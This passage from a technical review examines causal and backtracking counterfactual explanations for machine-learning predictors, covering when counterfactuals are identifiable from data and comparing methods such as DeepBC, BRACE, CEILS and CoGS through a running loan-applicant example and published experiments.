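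Distance in noise terms is still a sensible choice because it treats savings that follow from a higher salary as part of one change, whereas a feature distance counts them as a second change. But Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) write in *Transporting the Past* that preferring the smallest change is itself a modelling choice, which does not follow from keeping the equations. They varied the backtracking conditional in two small simulated models while keeping the equations, the observation and the antecedent fixed. When they tightened the conditional, the average distance moved by the noise fell from 2.57 to 0.15 in one model and from 2.21 to 0.07 in the other.

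### Leaving downstream noise alone

Kladny and colleagues also describe a stricter form of compliance. Only noise terms upstream of the antecedent can help make it true. Changing any others would add distance without helping, so they keep their actual values in the most likely counterfactual, and features downstream of the antecedent change only as its effects.

This condition does rule out some inputs. If the antecedent is a salary of 85,000, then U₂ must stay at 2,500 and savings must be 28,000, whatever weights the modeller chooses. Leaving savings unchanged at 25,000 would violate the condition, even though it satisfies the savings equation.

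The condition rules out little when the antecedent is a prediction. Every feature that the predictor uses causes Ŷ, so the noise terms of all these features are upstream of Ŷ. For the bank's score, both U₁ and U₂ may change, and every combination of salary and savings that earns the loan remains available. The condition restricts only features that the predictor ignores and that affect none of the features it uses. The distance function therefore matters much more when explaining a predictor than when answering "had the salary been higher".

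### Limiting the noise

The equations do exclude inputs if the noise terms can't take every value. Suppose nobody's savings differ from 30 per cent of their salary by more than 5,000. Both answers in the table are then impossible because they need noise terms of 7,019 and 6,500. The nearest possible alternative has a salary of 80,000 and savings of 29,000. De Aguas and Jullum's scope has a similar effect because it fixes some noise terms at their actual values.

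The bell curves in DeepBC's networks have no such limits, so for single numbers the method relies on distance alone. For photographs of faces, however, Kladny and colleagues' decoder turns 512 noise values and four attributes into 128 × 128 pixels with three colours each, or 49,152 numbers. It can produce very few of the possible images, whatever the noise values, so the image equation excludes the rest. This helps keep the results looking like faces, but it doesn't ensure that the causal relations between attributes such as age and baldness are right.

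Interventions can produce outcomes that a model's unchanged equations cannot. Liu and colleagues tested this in three simulated models. The unchanged equations could reproduce all the interventional outcomes in a model with five variables, 88 per cent in one with six, and none in one with ten. The theorem that every interventional counterfactual is also a possible backtracking counterfactual therefore depends on its assumption of invertibility and on the noise having enough range.

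Liu and colleagues' own method extends backtracking to mechanisms that are not invertible. With such mechanisms, an observation is consistent with a range of noise values, and the method moves each one to the nearest point that makes the antecedent true. They prove that this gives the smallest average squared change. Suppose people own a home if their salary plus a noise term reaches 90,000, and an applicant with a salary of 75,000 does not own one. We know only that the applicant's noise term is below 15,000. If the applicant was 2,000 short of the threshold, then had they owned a home, their salary would have been 76,000. If they were 8,000 short, it would have been 79,000. The salary rises by half the shortfall because, with equal weights, the noise terms for salary and home ownership share the change equally. Since we don't know the shortfall, the answer is a distribution over salaries.

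In that distribution the two new noise terms depend on each other, since they always add up to 90,000. Liu and colleagues offer a second version that requires the new noise terms to be independent, as they are in the original model. This can change the result, as in one of their examples, where the first version divides its probability equally between two outcomes and the second returns only one. They don't consider dependence an error in itself, because learning the value of a common effect can make independent causes dependent. Independence matters for interpreting the new noise terms as the noise of a whole population. Both versions assume that the graph, the equations and the noise distribution are known, and the number of possible noise settings can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

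### Getting the graph right

One might expect a wrong causal graph to spoil every explanation. In a simple but important case it makes no difference. Suppose that all equations are linear, all noise terms follow bell curves, and DeepBC gives equal weight to standardised noise terms. The squared distance between the noise terms of x and x′ is then

> (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. This formula contains no arrows. Any graph whose fitted equations reproduce Σ gives the same distance and so the same explanation.

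For example, someone might wrongly believe that savings determine salary. A regression on data from the true model would give them

> savings := V₁
> salary := 1.97 × savings + constant + V₂

and DeepBC would still return a salary of 83,000 and savings of 28,400. A closest-input search that used this distance would find the same answer with no causal model at all. Kladny and colleagues suspect something similar for images. They write that, under certain conditions on the distance and on how causes produce the picture, a non-causal search may yield compliant results implicitly.

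The graph starts to matter when the weights are unequal. For the same antecedent, a salary of 85,000, the correct graph gives savings of 28,000 whatever the weights. In the reversed graph, savings cause salary, so the higher salary may come from higher savings, from V₂ or from both. The counterfactual savings can be anything from 25,000 to about 30,083, depending on the weights. Kladny and colleagues found this pattern with images of handwritten digits when they reversed the arrow between stroke thickness and intensity.

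However, this sensitivity to the weights can't show which graph is right. In the reversed graph, if the savings had been 30,000, the salary would have been 84,836 whatever the weights. Each graph gives a stable answer when the changed variable is the first cause in that graph. Users of DeepBC need other grounds for the direction of the arrows, and for believing that the trained networks are close to the true equations.

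### Closeness in features as well

Fatemi and colleagues object that DeepBC does not account for how far the features move. A counterfactual with similar noise terms may look quite different from the actual person, so it may be hard to interpret and no longer meets the original aim of finding a nearby input. In their credit example, DeepBC changes the applicant's age as well as the loan. BRACE balances the distance between noise terms against the distance between features. As λ grows, its counterfactuals approach DeepBC's. With squared dollar distances and λ = 1, it gives our loan applicant a salary of 76,528 and savings of 29,694, between the two rows of the table.

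In their experiments, Fatemi and colleagues measure the change in the features by summing the absolute changes, which favours explanations that change few features. For the noise terms, they use straight-line distance. In the loan example, measured in dollars, these distances leave the salary unchanged and raise the savings to 30,000 unless λ exceeds 1.6.

A drawback of the balance is that BRACE no longer keeps downstream noise fixed. Suppose a bank looks only at salary and requires 85,000. DeepBC returns savings of 28,000, as the savings equation implies for this applicant. With the distances that Fatemi and colleagues use, again in dollars, BRACE leaves savings at 25,000 unless λ exceeds about 3.5, because changing the noise term adds less to its objective than changing savings would.

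Fatemi and colleagues also fault the approach of von Kügelgen and colleagues because the user has to choose the backtracking conditional. BRACE doesn't avoid that choice. As they show themselves, it finds the most likely counterfactual under the conditional

> P_B(u′ | u) ∝ exp(−d_X(F(u), F(u′)) − λ · d_U(u, u′))

so the user now chooses two distances and λ. Because d_X depends on all the noise terms together, this conditional also generally lacks a property that von Kügelgen and colleagues recommended, that each noise term should change independently of the others.

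By a further theorem, BRACE outperforms Karimi and colleagues' search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort. The theorem assumes a linear predictor, linear equations, convex distances, and that effort is measured by the distance between the old and new features. The proof shows that, among inputs at the same noise distance, one is at least as close to the original as the result of the least-effort intervention.

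That cost function makes the comparison mostly uninformative. Intervening on all features at once can produce any input, at a cost equal to its distance from the original, so the lowest-cost intervention produces the closest input. BRACE matches that distance at λ = 0 and can't improve on it. Fatemi and colleagues' credit example is consistent with this, since closest-input search and the interventional method return the same input. Finding the lowest-cost intervention differs from finding the closest input when cost measures the effort of the actions, because savings that follow from a raise then add nothing to the cost.

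BRACE avoids searching through every subset of features, although Fatemi and colleagues note that the problem it solves is still NP-hard in general for complex predictors. BRACE's answer, unlike an intervention, doesn't specify which features to act on and which to leave to their usual causes.

### A probability distribution without a causal model

The exponential formulas above may suggest that probability is what makes these methods causal. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, shows that ordinary closest-input search has the same form. It finds the most likely value of a distribution over inputs:

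> p(x′ | x, y′) ∝ exp(−η · loss(f(x′), y′)) × exp(−d(x, x′))

The first factor is larger for inputs whose prediction is near the target, and the second is larger for inputs near the actual input. Maximising the product means minimising η · loss + d, which is Wachter and colleagues' penalised objective with η in place of λ. DeepBC's penalty formula has the same form, with noise terms instead of features.

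De Aguas and Jullum mention Kinjo's approach alongside DeepBC as an explanation based on the most likely counterfactual, but the two are similar only in their mathematics. Kinjo's second factor is a preference that the user specifies, and Kinjo states explicitly that it does not represent how the data arise. The approach has no equations linking the features, so it has no causal model for the explanation to comply with.

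The distribution allows different rules for picking an explanation from it. Kinjo compared several on simulated data with two features, where the inputs that reached the target lay along a curve. The average of the distribution lay off the curve and missed the target, with a squared error of 3.65. An approximation of the most likely input had an error of 0.43, and solving the penalised problem directly gave an error of 0.01.

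Another rule minimises the average error in the worst 10 per cent of cases where people carry out the advice imprecisely. With ten features, its recommendation reached the target in 97.5 per cent of trials with small random errors, compared with 54 per cent for the direct solution, but it required a change more than twice as large. One could apply the same rules to DeepBC's sampled noise terms. Averaging those terms would carry the same risk, because with curved equations the average of many noise settings that satisfy the antecedent may not satisfy it.

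## Proofs about what data can establish

An explanation can be consistent with a wrong causal model. "Had the salary been 85,000, the savings would have been 28,000" follows from the savings equation, but the bank also needs a reason to believe that equation. For counterfactuals about individuals, even unlimited data cannot provide that reason without further assumptions.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

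Suppose a bank offers its borrowers a budgeting course. X is 1 if a borrower takes the course, and Y is 1 if the borrower repays. A fair coin decides X. A second fair coin, U, stands for everything else that affects repayment. Consider two models:

> Model A: Y := U
> Model B: Y := X XOR U

X XOR U is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. The course affects nobody in model A, but in model B it turns every would-be defaulter into a repayer and every would-be repayer into a defaulter.

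Both models predict that half of the borrowers repay, with or without the course. This holds whether the bank only observes who takes the course or assigns people to it at random, so no survey or experiment of this kind can distinguish the models. The models differ on what would have happened to a borrower who skipped the course and defaulted (X = 0, Y = 0). Abduction gives U = 0 in both, but if this borrower had taken the course, they would still have defaulted under model A and would have repaid under model B. Any mix of borrowers who follow A and borrowers who follow B would produce the same data, so the probability that the course would have helped this borrower could be anything from 0 to 1.

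A counterfactual is *identifiable* within a class of models if all models in the class that agree on the data also agree on the counterfactual. This counterfactual is not identifiable in any class that contains both A and B.

The savings equation has similar rivals. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, give a pair of models that differ only in whether the noise term changes sign with the cause. Applied to the loan applicant, the rival equation could be

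> savings := 0.3 × salary + U₂ if the salary is below 80,000
> savings := 0.3 × salary − U₂ otherwise

The noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, so changing its sign leaves the distribution the same, and both equations predict the same spread of savings at every salary. But this applicant's noise term is 2,500, so the rival model gives savings of 23,000 at a salary of 85,000. The bank's formula then gives a score of 200,000, the same as before the raise.

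A sudden reversal at 80,000 is far-fetched, but milder versions are not. If people's thriftiness at a salary of 75,000, compared with others on that salary, had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1 with their thriftiness at 85,000, a raise to 85,000, which is only just enough in the original model, would get the applicant the loan with a probability of about 41 per cent. The correlation can't be estimated from the data because nobody earns both salaries at once. Observing the applicant before and after a real raise would help only if nothing else in the applicant's circumstances had changed.

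### What an assumption has to rule out

Models A and B are both invertible, so invertibility alone does not make a counterfactual identifiable. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove what else is necessary. Two invertible equations f and f′ give the same counterfactuals if and only if there is a relabelling g of the noise such that

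> f(x, u) = f′(x, g(u)) for all x and u

Recording the noise in cents instead of dollars is such a relabelling and doesn't change any answers. But to turn model A into model B, we would have to keep U the same when X = 0 and swap its two values when X = 1. Because this relabelling depends on X, "the same person with the course" means something different in each model. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives the same condition for neural causal models. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) extends it to whole models: two models agree on all counterfactuals if we can match their noise terms one by one in this way.

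Additive noise is the simplest assumption that excludes harmful relabellings. *CAFE* includes a proof that, with additive noise and no hidden variables, the data and the causal graph determine each individual's counterfactual. The average savings at each salary give the function, and each person's deviation from that average is their noise. Data can also count against the assumption, which implies that the spread of savings around the average is the same at every salary. If people saved different shares of their salary, the spread would grow with salary, and a bank with enough data would notice. But the model with the change of sign also passes this test, so passing it does not confirm that the noise is additive.

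The graph must also be right. The reversed graph, in which savings cause salary, can fit the data equally well, but under that graph a raise to 85,000 would leave savings at 25,000. *CAFE*'s network therefore predicts a distribution that weights the answer from each graph by that graph's probability, given the data and the simulated models used in training. In other cases the data determine the causal direction. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Causal Autoregressive Flows* for a family of neural models that includes models with additive noise and models with noise whose scale depends on the causes.

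### Keeping everyone's rank

For variables that are single numbers, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give a more general condition. The noise must be independent of the causes, and the equation must be *monotone*: a larger noise term always gives a larger value, or always a smaller one, whatever the causes are. The proof works by matching ranks. Suppose that someone with causes x has the value v, and let F(v | x) be the share of people with the same causes whose value is no larger. If the equation is increasing, this is also the rank of the person's noise term. The noise does not depend on the causes, so the rank carries over to other causes x′:

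> counterfactual value = the value with rank F(v | x) among people with causes x′

The applicant's savings are one standard deviation above the average for a salary of 75,000, higher than those of about 84 per cent of people on that salary. Among people who earn 85,000, the savings at that rank are 28,000. The bank can calculate this number from the data without knowing the equation. If people saved different shares of their salary, the same procedure would give 28,333, the answer from the multiplicative model.

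The assumption means that individuals stay in the same order when the causes change. This excludes model B, where the course reverses the order of borrowers, and leaves model A. The assumption seems reasonable for Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' video-streaming example, where the noise is the capacity of a network link and more capacity always means faster downloads. In their simulation, the method's squared error was between 4 and 10 per cent of that of a standard simulator that ignores how the chosen video quality affects download speed. The assumption is harder to defend for a medicine that helps some patients and harms others.

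In *Causal normalizing flows*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) show that observational data identify a causal model if the causal order of the variables is known, and that normalizing flows arranged in this order can recover it. Tan and colleagues group this result with others that rely on monotone or invertible equations. For single numbers, the two conditions are closely related, because a continuous, invertible function must be either increasing or decreasing, and it can't switch between the two while the causes change smoothly. Flows for features such as salary therefore tend to preserve ranks by design. When a cause is yes-or-no, such as taking the course, smoothness doesn't prevent the function from switching.

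Tan and colleagues ask whether monotone equations are necessary. In their robotics examples, the same small push can move an object in opposite directions, depending on how the robot touches it. They prove that such reversals are harmless if every equation is invertible and the relabelling between any two models that fit the data does not depend on the causes. This covers more situations, but the condition on relabelling is almost the same as the conclusion. We can build a rival to any invertible model with a continuous noise term by reversing the ranks above some value of a cause, as we did for savings. The rival fits the data just as well, so we can't establish the condition from the data, and the user has to exclude such rivals on other grounds.

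In simulations with sudden reversals, the paper's network had an average squared error of 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for three other methods. But the paper's counterexample shows that data cannot always reveal a reversal, so the improvement must depend partly on how well the network's built-in restrictions suited the simulated equations.

### Variables made of many numbers

The noise in a photograph consists of hundreds of numbers, so it has no single ranking to preserve. Suppose two of these numbers are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by any angle leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and the angle can change smoothly with a cause such as age. Even an invertible, smooth model could therefore turn some of a person's hair colour into face shape as the person ages, while still producing the right distribution of photographs at every age.

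De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace ranks with a condition that works for lists of numbers. For any two noise values u and v and the same causes x, it requires

> (f(x, u) − f(x, v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the inequality requires the outputs to move broadly in the same direction as the noise. *Optimal transport*, which moves one distribution onto another with the smallest average squared distance, can provide such an equation. A theorem by Yann Brenier implies that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one map does this, and that it satisfies the inequality. The "dynamic" version moves the noise gradually along a flow, which a neural network can learn to approximate.

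This makes the counterfactual unique once the modeller fixes the noise distribution, which the main theorem assumes is uniform over a cube. The noise must also be independent of the causes, have as many dimensions as the outcome, and satisfy some smoothness conditions. None of this is a reason to believe that the real process moves noise over the shortest distance.

The map from actual to counterfactual outcomes does not always satisfy the same inequality, although the theorem includes the claim that it does. Suppose the noise (a, b) is uniform over a square, the actual causes give the outcome (a, b/10), and the counterfactual causes give (2a + b, a + b). Both are optimal transport maps. The noise values (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.9) give actual outcomes of (0.6, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.09), and counterfactual outcomes of (1.3, 0.7) and (1.7, 1.3). The inner product of the differences is −0.032, which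 violates the inequality. The counterfactual is still unique, but the order of individuals can change.

In one test, the noise sets the width and height of an ellipse, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is a point on the ellipse. Given one point, the method must infer where it would have been at every other angle. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' flow had an average error of 607 per cent when the noise was independent of the angle. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reduced this to 0.76 per cent with optimal transport, and to 2.3 per cent with an ordinary flow of their own. In the original version of this simulation, the equations multiply each noise number by a positive factor that depends on the angle, so they satisfy the inequality. The test therefore supports the method where its assumption is true, but nobody can check whether the assumption is true for photographs.

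### Hidden common causes

Most of these results assume that no hidden factor influences both a variable and its causes. Suppose that family wealth raises both salaries and savings, and that people save 20 per cent of any raise. A regression that ignores wealth might give 30 per cent instead. The additive model would then predict savings of 28,000 at a salary of 85,000, but the applicant would actually have 27,000 and the bank would refuse the loan.

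Rank matching fails for the same reason, because people who earn 85,000 come from wealthier families on average, so they are no longer a fair comparison. Causal normalizing flows rely on recovering independent noise terms, but a hidden common cause makes them dependent. Tan and colleagues' theorem remains true, but more rival models fit the data, so its condition is harder to justify.

Additional measurements can help:

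- *An instrument* is something that affects the savings only through the salary, such as a lottery for pay supplements. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that it restores identifiability if the equation is monotone, the causes take finitely many values, and the instrument takes at least as many values and affects the causes strongly. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend this to outcomes with many numbers, using optimal transport.
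- *A backdoor variable* accounts for the whole connection between the causes and the noise, as family wealth would if the bank recorded it. Invertibility is then enough, even for outcomes with many numbers, provided that the variable changes the noise distribution in enough different ways and the equations are smooth.
- *A front-door variable* carries the whole effect of the cause and is not itself affected by the hidden factor. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that invertibility is enough here too, under similar conditions.

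Measuring a common cause makes monotone equations unnecessary because it makes reversals detectable. If people from wealthy families save more than others at low salaries, the equation with the change of sign implies that they save less than others at salaries above 80,000, and the bank can check whether they do.

### Recourse without the true equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, apply the problem to recourse, which is advice on how a person can change a model's decision. They construct two causal models with three features that agree on all observations and experiments but disagree about one individual. If that individual's first feature had been different, the third would have been 0 under one model and K under the other, where K can be arbitrarily large. So in general, no amount or kind of data can guarantee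 recourse without the true equations, unless the features the person changes have no effects on other features.

For the loan applicant, the exception covers the advice to increase savings to 30,000, which works whatever the savings equation is, but not the advice to get a raise, which depends on that equation. Requiring the "true equations" is also slightly stronger than necessary, since a model that differs only in how it labels the noise gives the same advice.

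Karimi and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which require the causal graph and assume that there are no hidden common causes. One keeps additive bell-curve noise but averages over many possible functions, using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. The result is a distribution over counterfactuals for the individual. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It predicts the average effect of an action on people who share all the features that the action can't change. Both choose the action that takes the least effort subject to

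> average of h − γ × standard deviation of h ≥ 0.5

where h is the predicted probability of a favourable decision and a larger γ means more caution.

The group average leaves out the loan applicant's noise term of 2,500. People who earn 90,000 have average savings of 27,000, which is just enough for the loan, so the method would recommend a salary of at least about 90,000 instead of 85,000. If the model with the change of sign is true, half of the group would get the loan at 90,000, but this applicant would have savings of 24,500 and still be refused.

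Karimi and colleagues tested the remedies on simulated people, for whom they could compute whether the advice would work:

| Basis of the advice | Worked: curved equations, additive noise | Worked: non-additive noise | Worked: simulated loans | Average effort: simulated loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted linear model | 54% | 98% | 19% | 15.4 |
| One fitted curved model | 91% | 70% | 41% | 15.6 |
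| Average over additive models | 100% | 95% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 98% | 100% | 94% | 23.7 |
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |

The loan results are for a linear classifier, and effort is measured relative to the range of each feature. Advice from a single fitted model often just missed the threshold, whereas the cautious methods usually crossed it by recommending larger changes. The extra change is a useful safety margin against errors in estimating the equations. It protects an individual less well if the correct model is a different one that fits the data equally well, because the margin is based only on the models the method considers.

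### What stays open when the equations are known

Identifying the noise terms up to relabelling is enough for interventional counterfactuals, but backtracking counterfactuals also depend on the scale of the noise terms, which the modeller has to choose.

Even with an agreed scale, data can show how noise terms vary across people, but not which alternative circumstances to pair with a given person's actual ones. The backtracking conditional specifies that pairing, and De Aguas and Jullum calculate how much one can still conclude without it.

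In their credit example, some applicants have high debt and the bank refuses them. We want to know how many of those whom the bank would approve in the counterfactual world would still have high debt there. Let φ be the share of all applicants who actually have high debt and are refused, τ the share approved in the counterfactual world, and γ the share approved there with high debt. At least φ + τ − 1 of all applicants must belong to both of the first two groups. If this number is positive, the answer lies between

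> lowest: max(0, φ + γ − 1) / (φ + τ − 1)
> highest: the smaller of 1 and min(φ, γ) / (φ + τ − 1)

With φ = 0.7, τ = 0.6 and γ = 0.55, at least 83 per cent would still have high debt, however one pairs the two worlds. With φ = 0.65, τ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If we also know that 35 per cent of all applicants have high debt, are actually refused and would be approved in the counterfactual world, the range narrows to 43–86 per cent.

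De Aguas and Jullum applied the bounds to census data, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Among people whose unfavourable prediction would become favourable in the counterfactual world, they asked what share would have at least a bachelor's degree there. They tried three scopes and three strengths of similarity between the worlds, for each sex separately. In 16 of these 18 configurations, the bounds were [0, 1], which rules out no possible share. Much of this follows from their backtracking rule, which largely preserves the distribution of the noise terms. About as many people therefore get a favourable prediction in one world as in the other, so φ + τ is close to 1.

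Adding the overlap, the share of people with an unfavourable actual prediction and a favourable counterfactual one, reduced the median width of the interval to 0.122. The narrower interval always contained the full model's answer, as expected, because that model also supplied the overlap. But no survey can measure the overlap, because it depends on both the actual and counterfactual predictions for the same people. Even τ and γ describe the counterfactual world, so they too have to come from a model or an assumption. De Aguas and Jullum suggest varying the overlap to see how much the explanation depends on it.

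## Experiments on tables of features

Researchers cannot determine from data alone how salary affects savings, so to test a causal explanation method they need another source for the equations that describe such effects. Some simulate the people and therefore know the equations. Others choose a causal graph and fit equations to real records, or write down a few rules they consider obvious, such as that age cannot decrease. This choice heavily affects what a test can show.

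### A penalty for breaking causal relations

Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, kept the closest-input search but changed its distance function. Under their *causal proximity loss*, a feature without modelled causes should stay close to its actual value, as usual. A feature with causes should be close to the value that its equation predicts from the new values of those causes:

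> sum of d(x′ᵢ, xᵢ) over features without modelled causes
> + sum of d(x′ᵢ, fᵢ(direct causes in x′)) over all other features

Here fᵢ gives the expected value. If a counterfactual raises the loan applicant's salary to 85,000, the loss pulls the savings towards the average for that salary, 25,500, although this applicant would have 28,000.

The person's actual savings don't appear in the formula. With additive noise, the loss penalises the size of the new noise term u′ᵢ, whereas DeepBC penalises the change u′ᵢ − uᵢ. With squared dollar distances, our applicant gets a salary of 78,000 and savings of 29,400, which seems reasonable next to DeepBC's 77,000 and 29,600. But every refused applicant with a salary of 75,000 gets the same answer. Someone with savings of 29,900 needs only 100 more, but the method would raise their salary by 3,000 and lower their savings by 500.

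Mahajan and colleagues argue in an appendix that their loss amounts to comparing the change in a feature with the change its equation predicts. This is true on average over many people, but an individual's noise does not average out.

The full loss requires the equations, so the paper also offers versions for people who know less. If only some equations are available, the method treats every other feature as having no causes. If someone knows only that a feature can't decrease, the method adds a penalty whenever it does. If someone knows only that one feature raises another, the method fits a straight line with a positive slope and uses it as the equation. In the last version, a person labels a sample of counterfactuals as feasible or not, and a neural network learns to produce more like the feasible ones.

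Mahajan and colleagues tested these versions on three data sets:

- *A small simulation* has three features. The third rises with the other two, but the outcome becomes less likely as the third rises. A good counterfactual must not raise the first two features without raising the third, or lower them without lowering it.
- *A simulation of Sangiovese grapes* has 14 features, and the number of bunches must rise and fall with the number of sprouts.
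- *Adult*, a data set of US census records, has a label for whether each person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. There is no agreed causal model, so the researchers imposed two rules: age can't fall, and anyone who gains education must also get older.

The experiment used a subset of the Adult dataset, chosen so that older people were more often in the low-income group. A search for likely inputs with a high income would then tend to lower a person's age. The comparison method was CEM, which uses a network trained on the data to keep its counterfactuals realistic.

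All methods changed the prediction nearly every time, but CEM satisfied the causal conditions in only about 40 per cent of cases on the grape and census data. It scored zero on the small simulation, where the score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, so it always failed at least one of the two conditions. The causal versions did better on all three data sets, though a different one came first each time. With 100 labelled examples, the version that learns from labels kept age from falling in nearly 80 per cent of cases.

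This is good evidence that realistic inputs can violate causal rules. It is weaker evidence that the causal versions give good explanations, because the researchers tuned every method to score as high as possible on the same rules, subject to limits on the other measures. One example shows what the rules miss. A single 41-year-old man has a blue-collar job and some college education, and his race is recorded as "Other". CEM suggests a master's degree at the age of 41 or even 40, which breaks the rule about age. The causal versions make him 44 to 47 years old, and all six of their counterfactuals satisfy both rules even though they also make him married and white.

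### Searching over the noise terms

CEILS, the method by Crupi and colleagues that runs an ordinary closest-input search on the residuals, keeps the person's own noise. It assumes additive noise and a given causal graph, and trains a small neural network to predict each feature from its causes. The change in a feature is

> fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes) + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the change in its noise term, which Crupi and colleagues interpret as the person's own action on that feature. This lets CEILS handle features that people can't change directly but can influence. If our loan applicant can add to the savings only by earning more, CEILS fixes U₂ and returns a salary of 85,000, whereas an ordinary search that may not touch the savings returns 100,000.

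The researchers compared CEILS with the same search applied directly to the features. In the table below, effort is the median total change over the cases where both methods found a counterfactual. This change is measured in features for the ordinary search and in noise terms for CEILS.

| Data | Found by ordinary search | Found by CEILS | Effort, ordinary search | Effort, CEILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
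| Simulation, X₂ open to direct change | 100% | 99% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Simulation, X₂ changes only through X₁ | 63.1% | 99.5% | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| German credit | 70% | 77% | 2.91 | 2.87 |
| Proteins in immune cells | 37.5% | 22.5% | 2.64 | 2.50 |
| Bank loans, credit rating open to direct change | 100% | 100% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Bank loans, credit rating changes only through other features | 21.8% | 81.6% | 2.16 | 1.35 |

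CEILS helps most when an important feature can change only through its causes. In the simulation, X₂ equals X₁ plus noise, and the outcome is favourable if a score, 3X₂ − X₁ plus some noise, is large enough. An ordinary search that holds X₂ fixed finds that lowering X₁ raises the score. But X₂ would fall along with X₁, so lowering X₁ by one unit would add one point to the score and remove three. For one simulated person, the ordinary search lowers X₁ by 0.266, which by the true equations would reduce the score by about 0.53. CEILS instead raises X₁ by 0.103.

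The bank data come from 220,304 real credit applications, with the credit rating serving as X₂. Most refusals are hard to reverse if the rating is held fixed, whereas CEILS can improve the rating by changing other features. In one example, however, CEILS recommends that the applicant be a customer of the bank for longer without getting older. Crupi and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that their graph should have treated it differently.

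The other rows show little benefit. On the German credit data, the researchers found no significant difference, perhaps because age has only a weak effect on the loan amount and therefore on its duration. On the protein data, CEILS found counterfactuals in only 18 of 80 cases, compared with 30 for the ordinary search, although all 30 required changes that the researchers had ruled out. They also report that CEILS improves effort in both versions of the simulation, but when X₂ can be changed directly, the ordinary search does better in their figures.

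Crupi and colleagues report that all of CEILS's counterfactuals are feasible, compared with 0 to 6 per cent for the ordinary search in the harder versions of the simulation and the bank data. CEILS gets a perfect score by design, because the researchers compute feasibility from changes in the noise terms, with the same fitted equations as CEILS, and CEILS never makes a forbidden change to those terms.

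### Paths that obey rules

Another approach drops the noise terms and requires a counterfactual to obey rules that have no exceptions. *CFGs* (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2024) calls a combination of feature values causally consistent if it satisfies every causal rule in a given list. An explanation is a path of such combinations, from the actual combination to one that receives a favourable decision. A step may change one feature directly or change other features as a consequence.

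*Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) describes CoGS, the successor to this method, using the example of a loan applicant called John. The bank refuses him because of his low credit score, which he can't change directly. CoGS recommends that he pay off his debt, after which his score rises and the bank approves the loan. An algorithm learns candidate rules from the data, a user approves them, and a logic solver searches for paths to approval.

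Equations with unrestricted noise exclude no inputs, a weakness that these rules avoid. However, few causal relations hold without exception. For example, people on the same salary have different savings, so no rule can replace the savings equation. The definitions by Dasgupta and colleagues also require the starting point to satisfy every rule, so an applicant who is an exception to a learned rule can't get an explanation.

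The rules in the published examples mostly keep records consistent. In the Adult data, CoGS changes a 28-year-old man's relationship from "unmarried" to "husband", and this "causes" his marital status to become "married", although both entries record the same fact. A rule for the German credit data similarly requires someone whose job is "unemployed" to have a matching entry for length of employment. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show how a raise would affect someone's savings.

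Dasgupta defines P as the cause of Q if P implies Q and not-P implies not-Q. In ordinary logic, this makes P and Q equivalent, so Q would also be the cause of P. The person who writes or approves the rule therefore has to specify which is the cause.

The results are preliminary. CoGS took between one and just over three seconds to find each of three example paths. The path for German credit leads from a good credit rating to a bad one, because the learned rules describe good ratings. For a third data set, about used cars, the algorithm found no causal rules. Dasgupta does not compare the paths with those of another method and names computing time as a limitation.

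### Checking explanations against the true equations

Researchers can use simulated data to check a non-causal tool's explanations against the true equations. Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, did this for DiCE, a popular tool that returns several different counterfactuals for each input. The data loosely describe students taking a course, with seven features such as grades and age. A student passes if a weighted sum plus noise reaches the average.

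Smith varied how two of the features, x₃ and x₇, relate to the outcome:

- In a *chain*, x₇ affects x₃, which affects the outcome.
- In a *fork*, x₃ affects both x₇ and the outcome.
- In a *collider*, x₇ and the outcome both affect x₃.

In each case, a predictor learned from all seven features, and DiCE found inputs that changed its prediction. Smith then recovered the student's noise terms, set the features to DiCE's values, and computed the outcome with the true equations. In 30 per cent of cases, the outcome differed from the new prediction.

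The sample contained only 30 examples, so even if Smith drew them at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. Also, the printed equation for x₃, the intended collider, includes x₇ but not the outcome, so x₃ would not be a common effect of the two.

The conflicts also have several possible causes. DiCE is designed to change the prediction Ŷ, while the check computes the outcome Y. If a student has an unfavourable noise term, perhaps because of an illness during the exam, a counterfactual that only just crosses the predictor's threshold could leave the student failing, even if the predictor were as good as possible and no feature affected another. Measuring how much of the 30 per cent comes from ignoring causal relations would require the conflict rate for a simulation without such relations. The test does show that a counterfactual can change the prediction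 without changing the student's outcome.

### Two loan applicants and four methods

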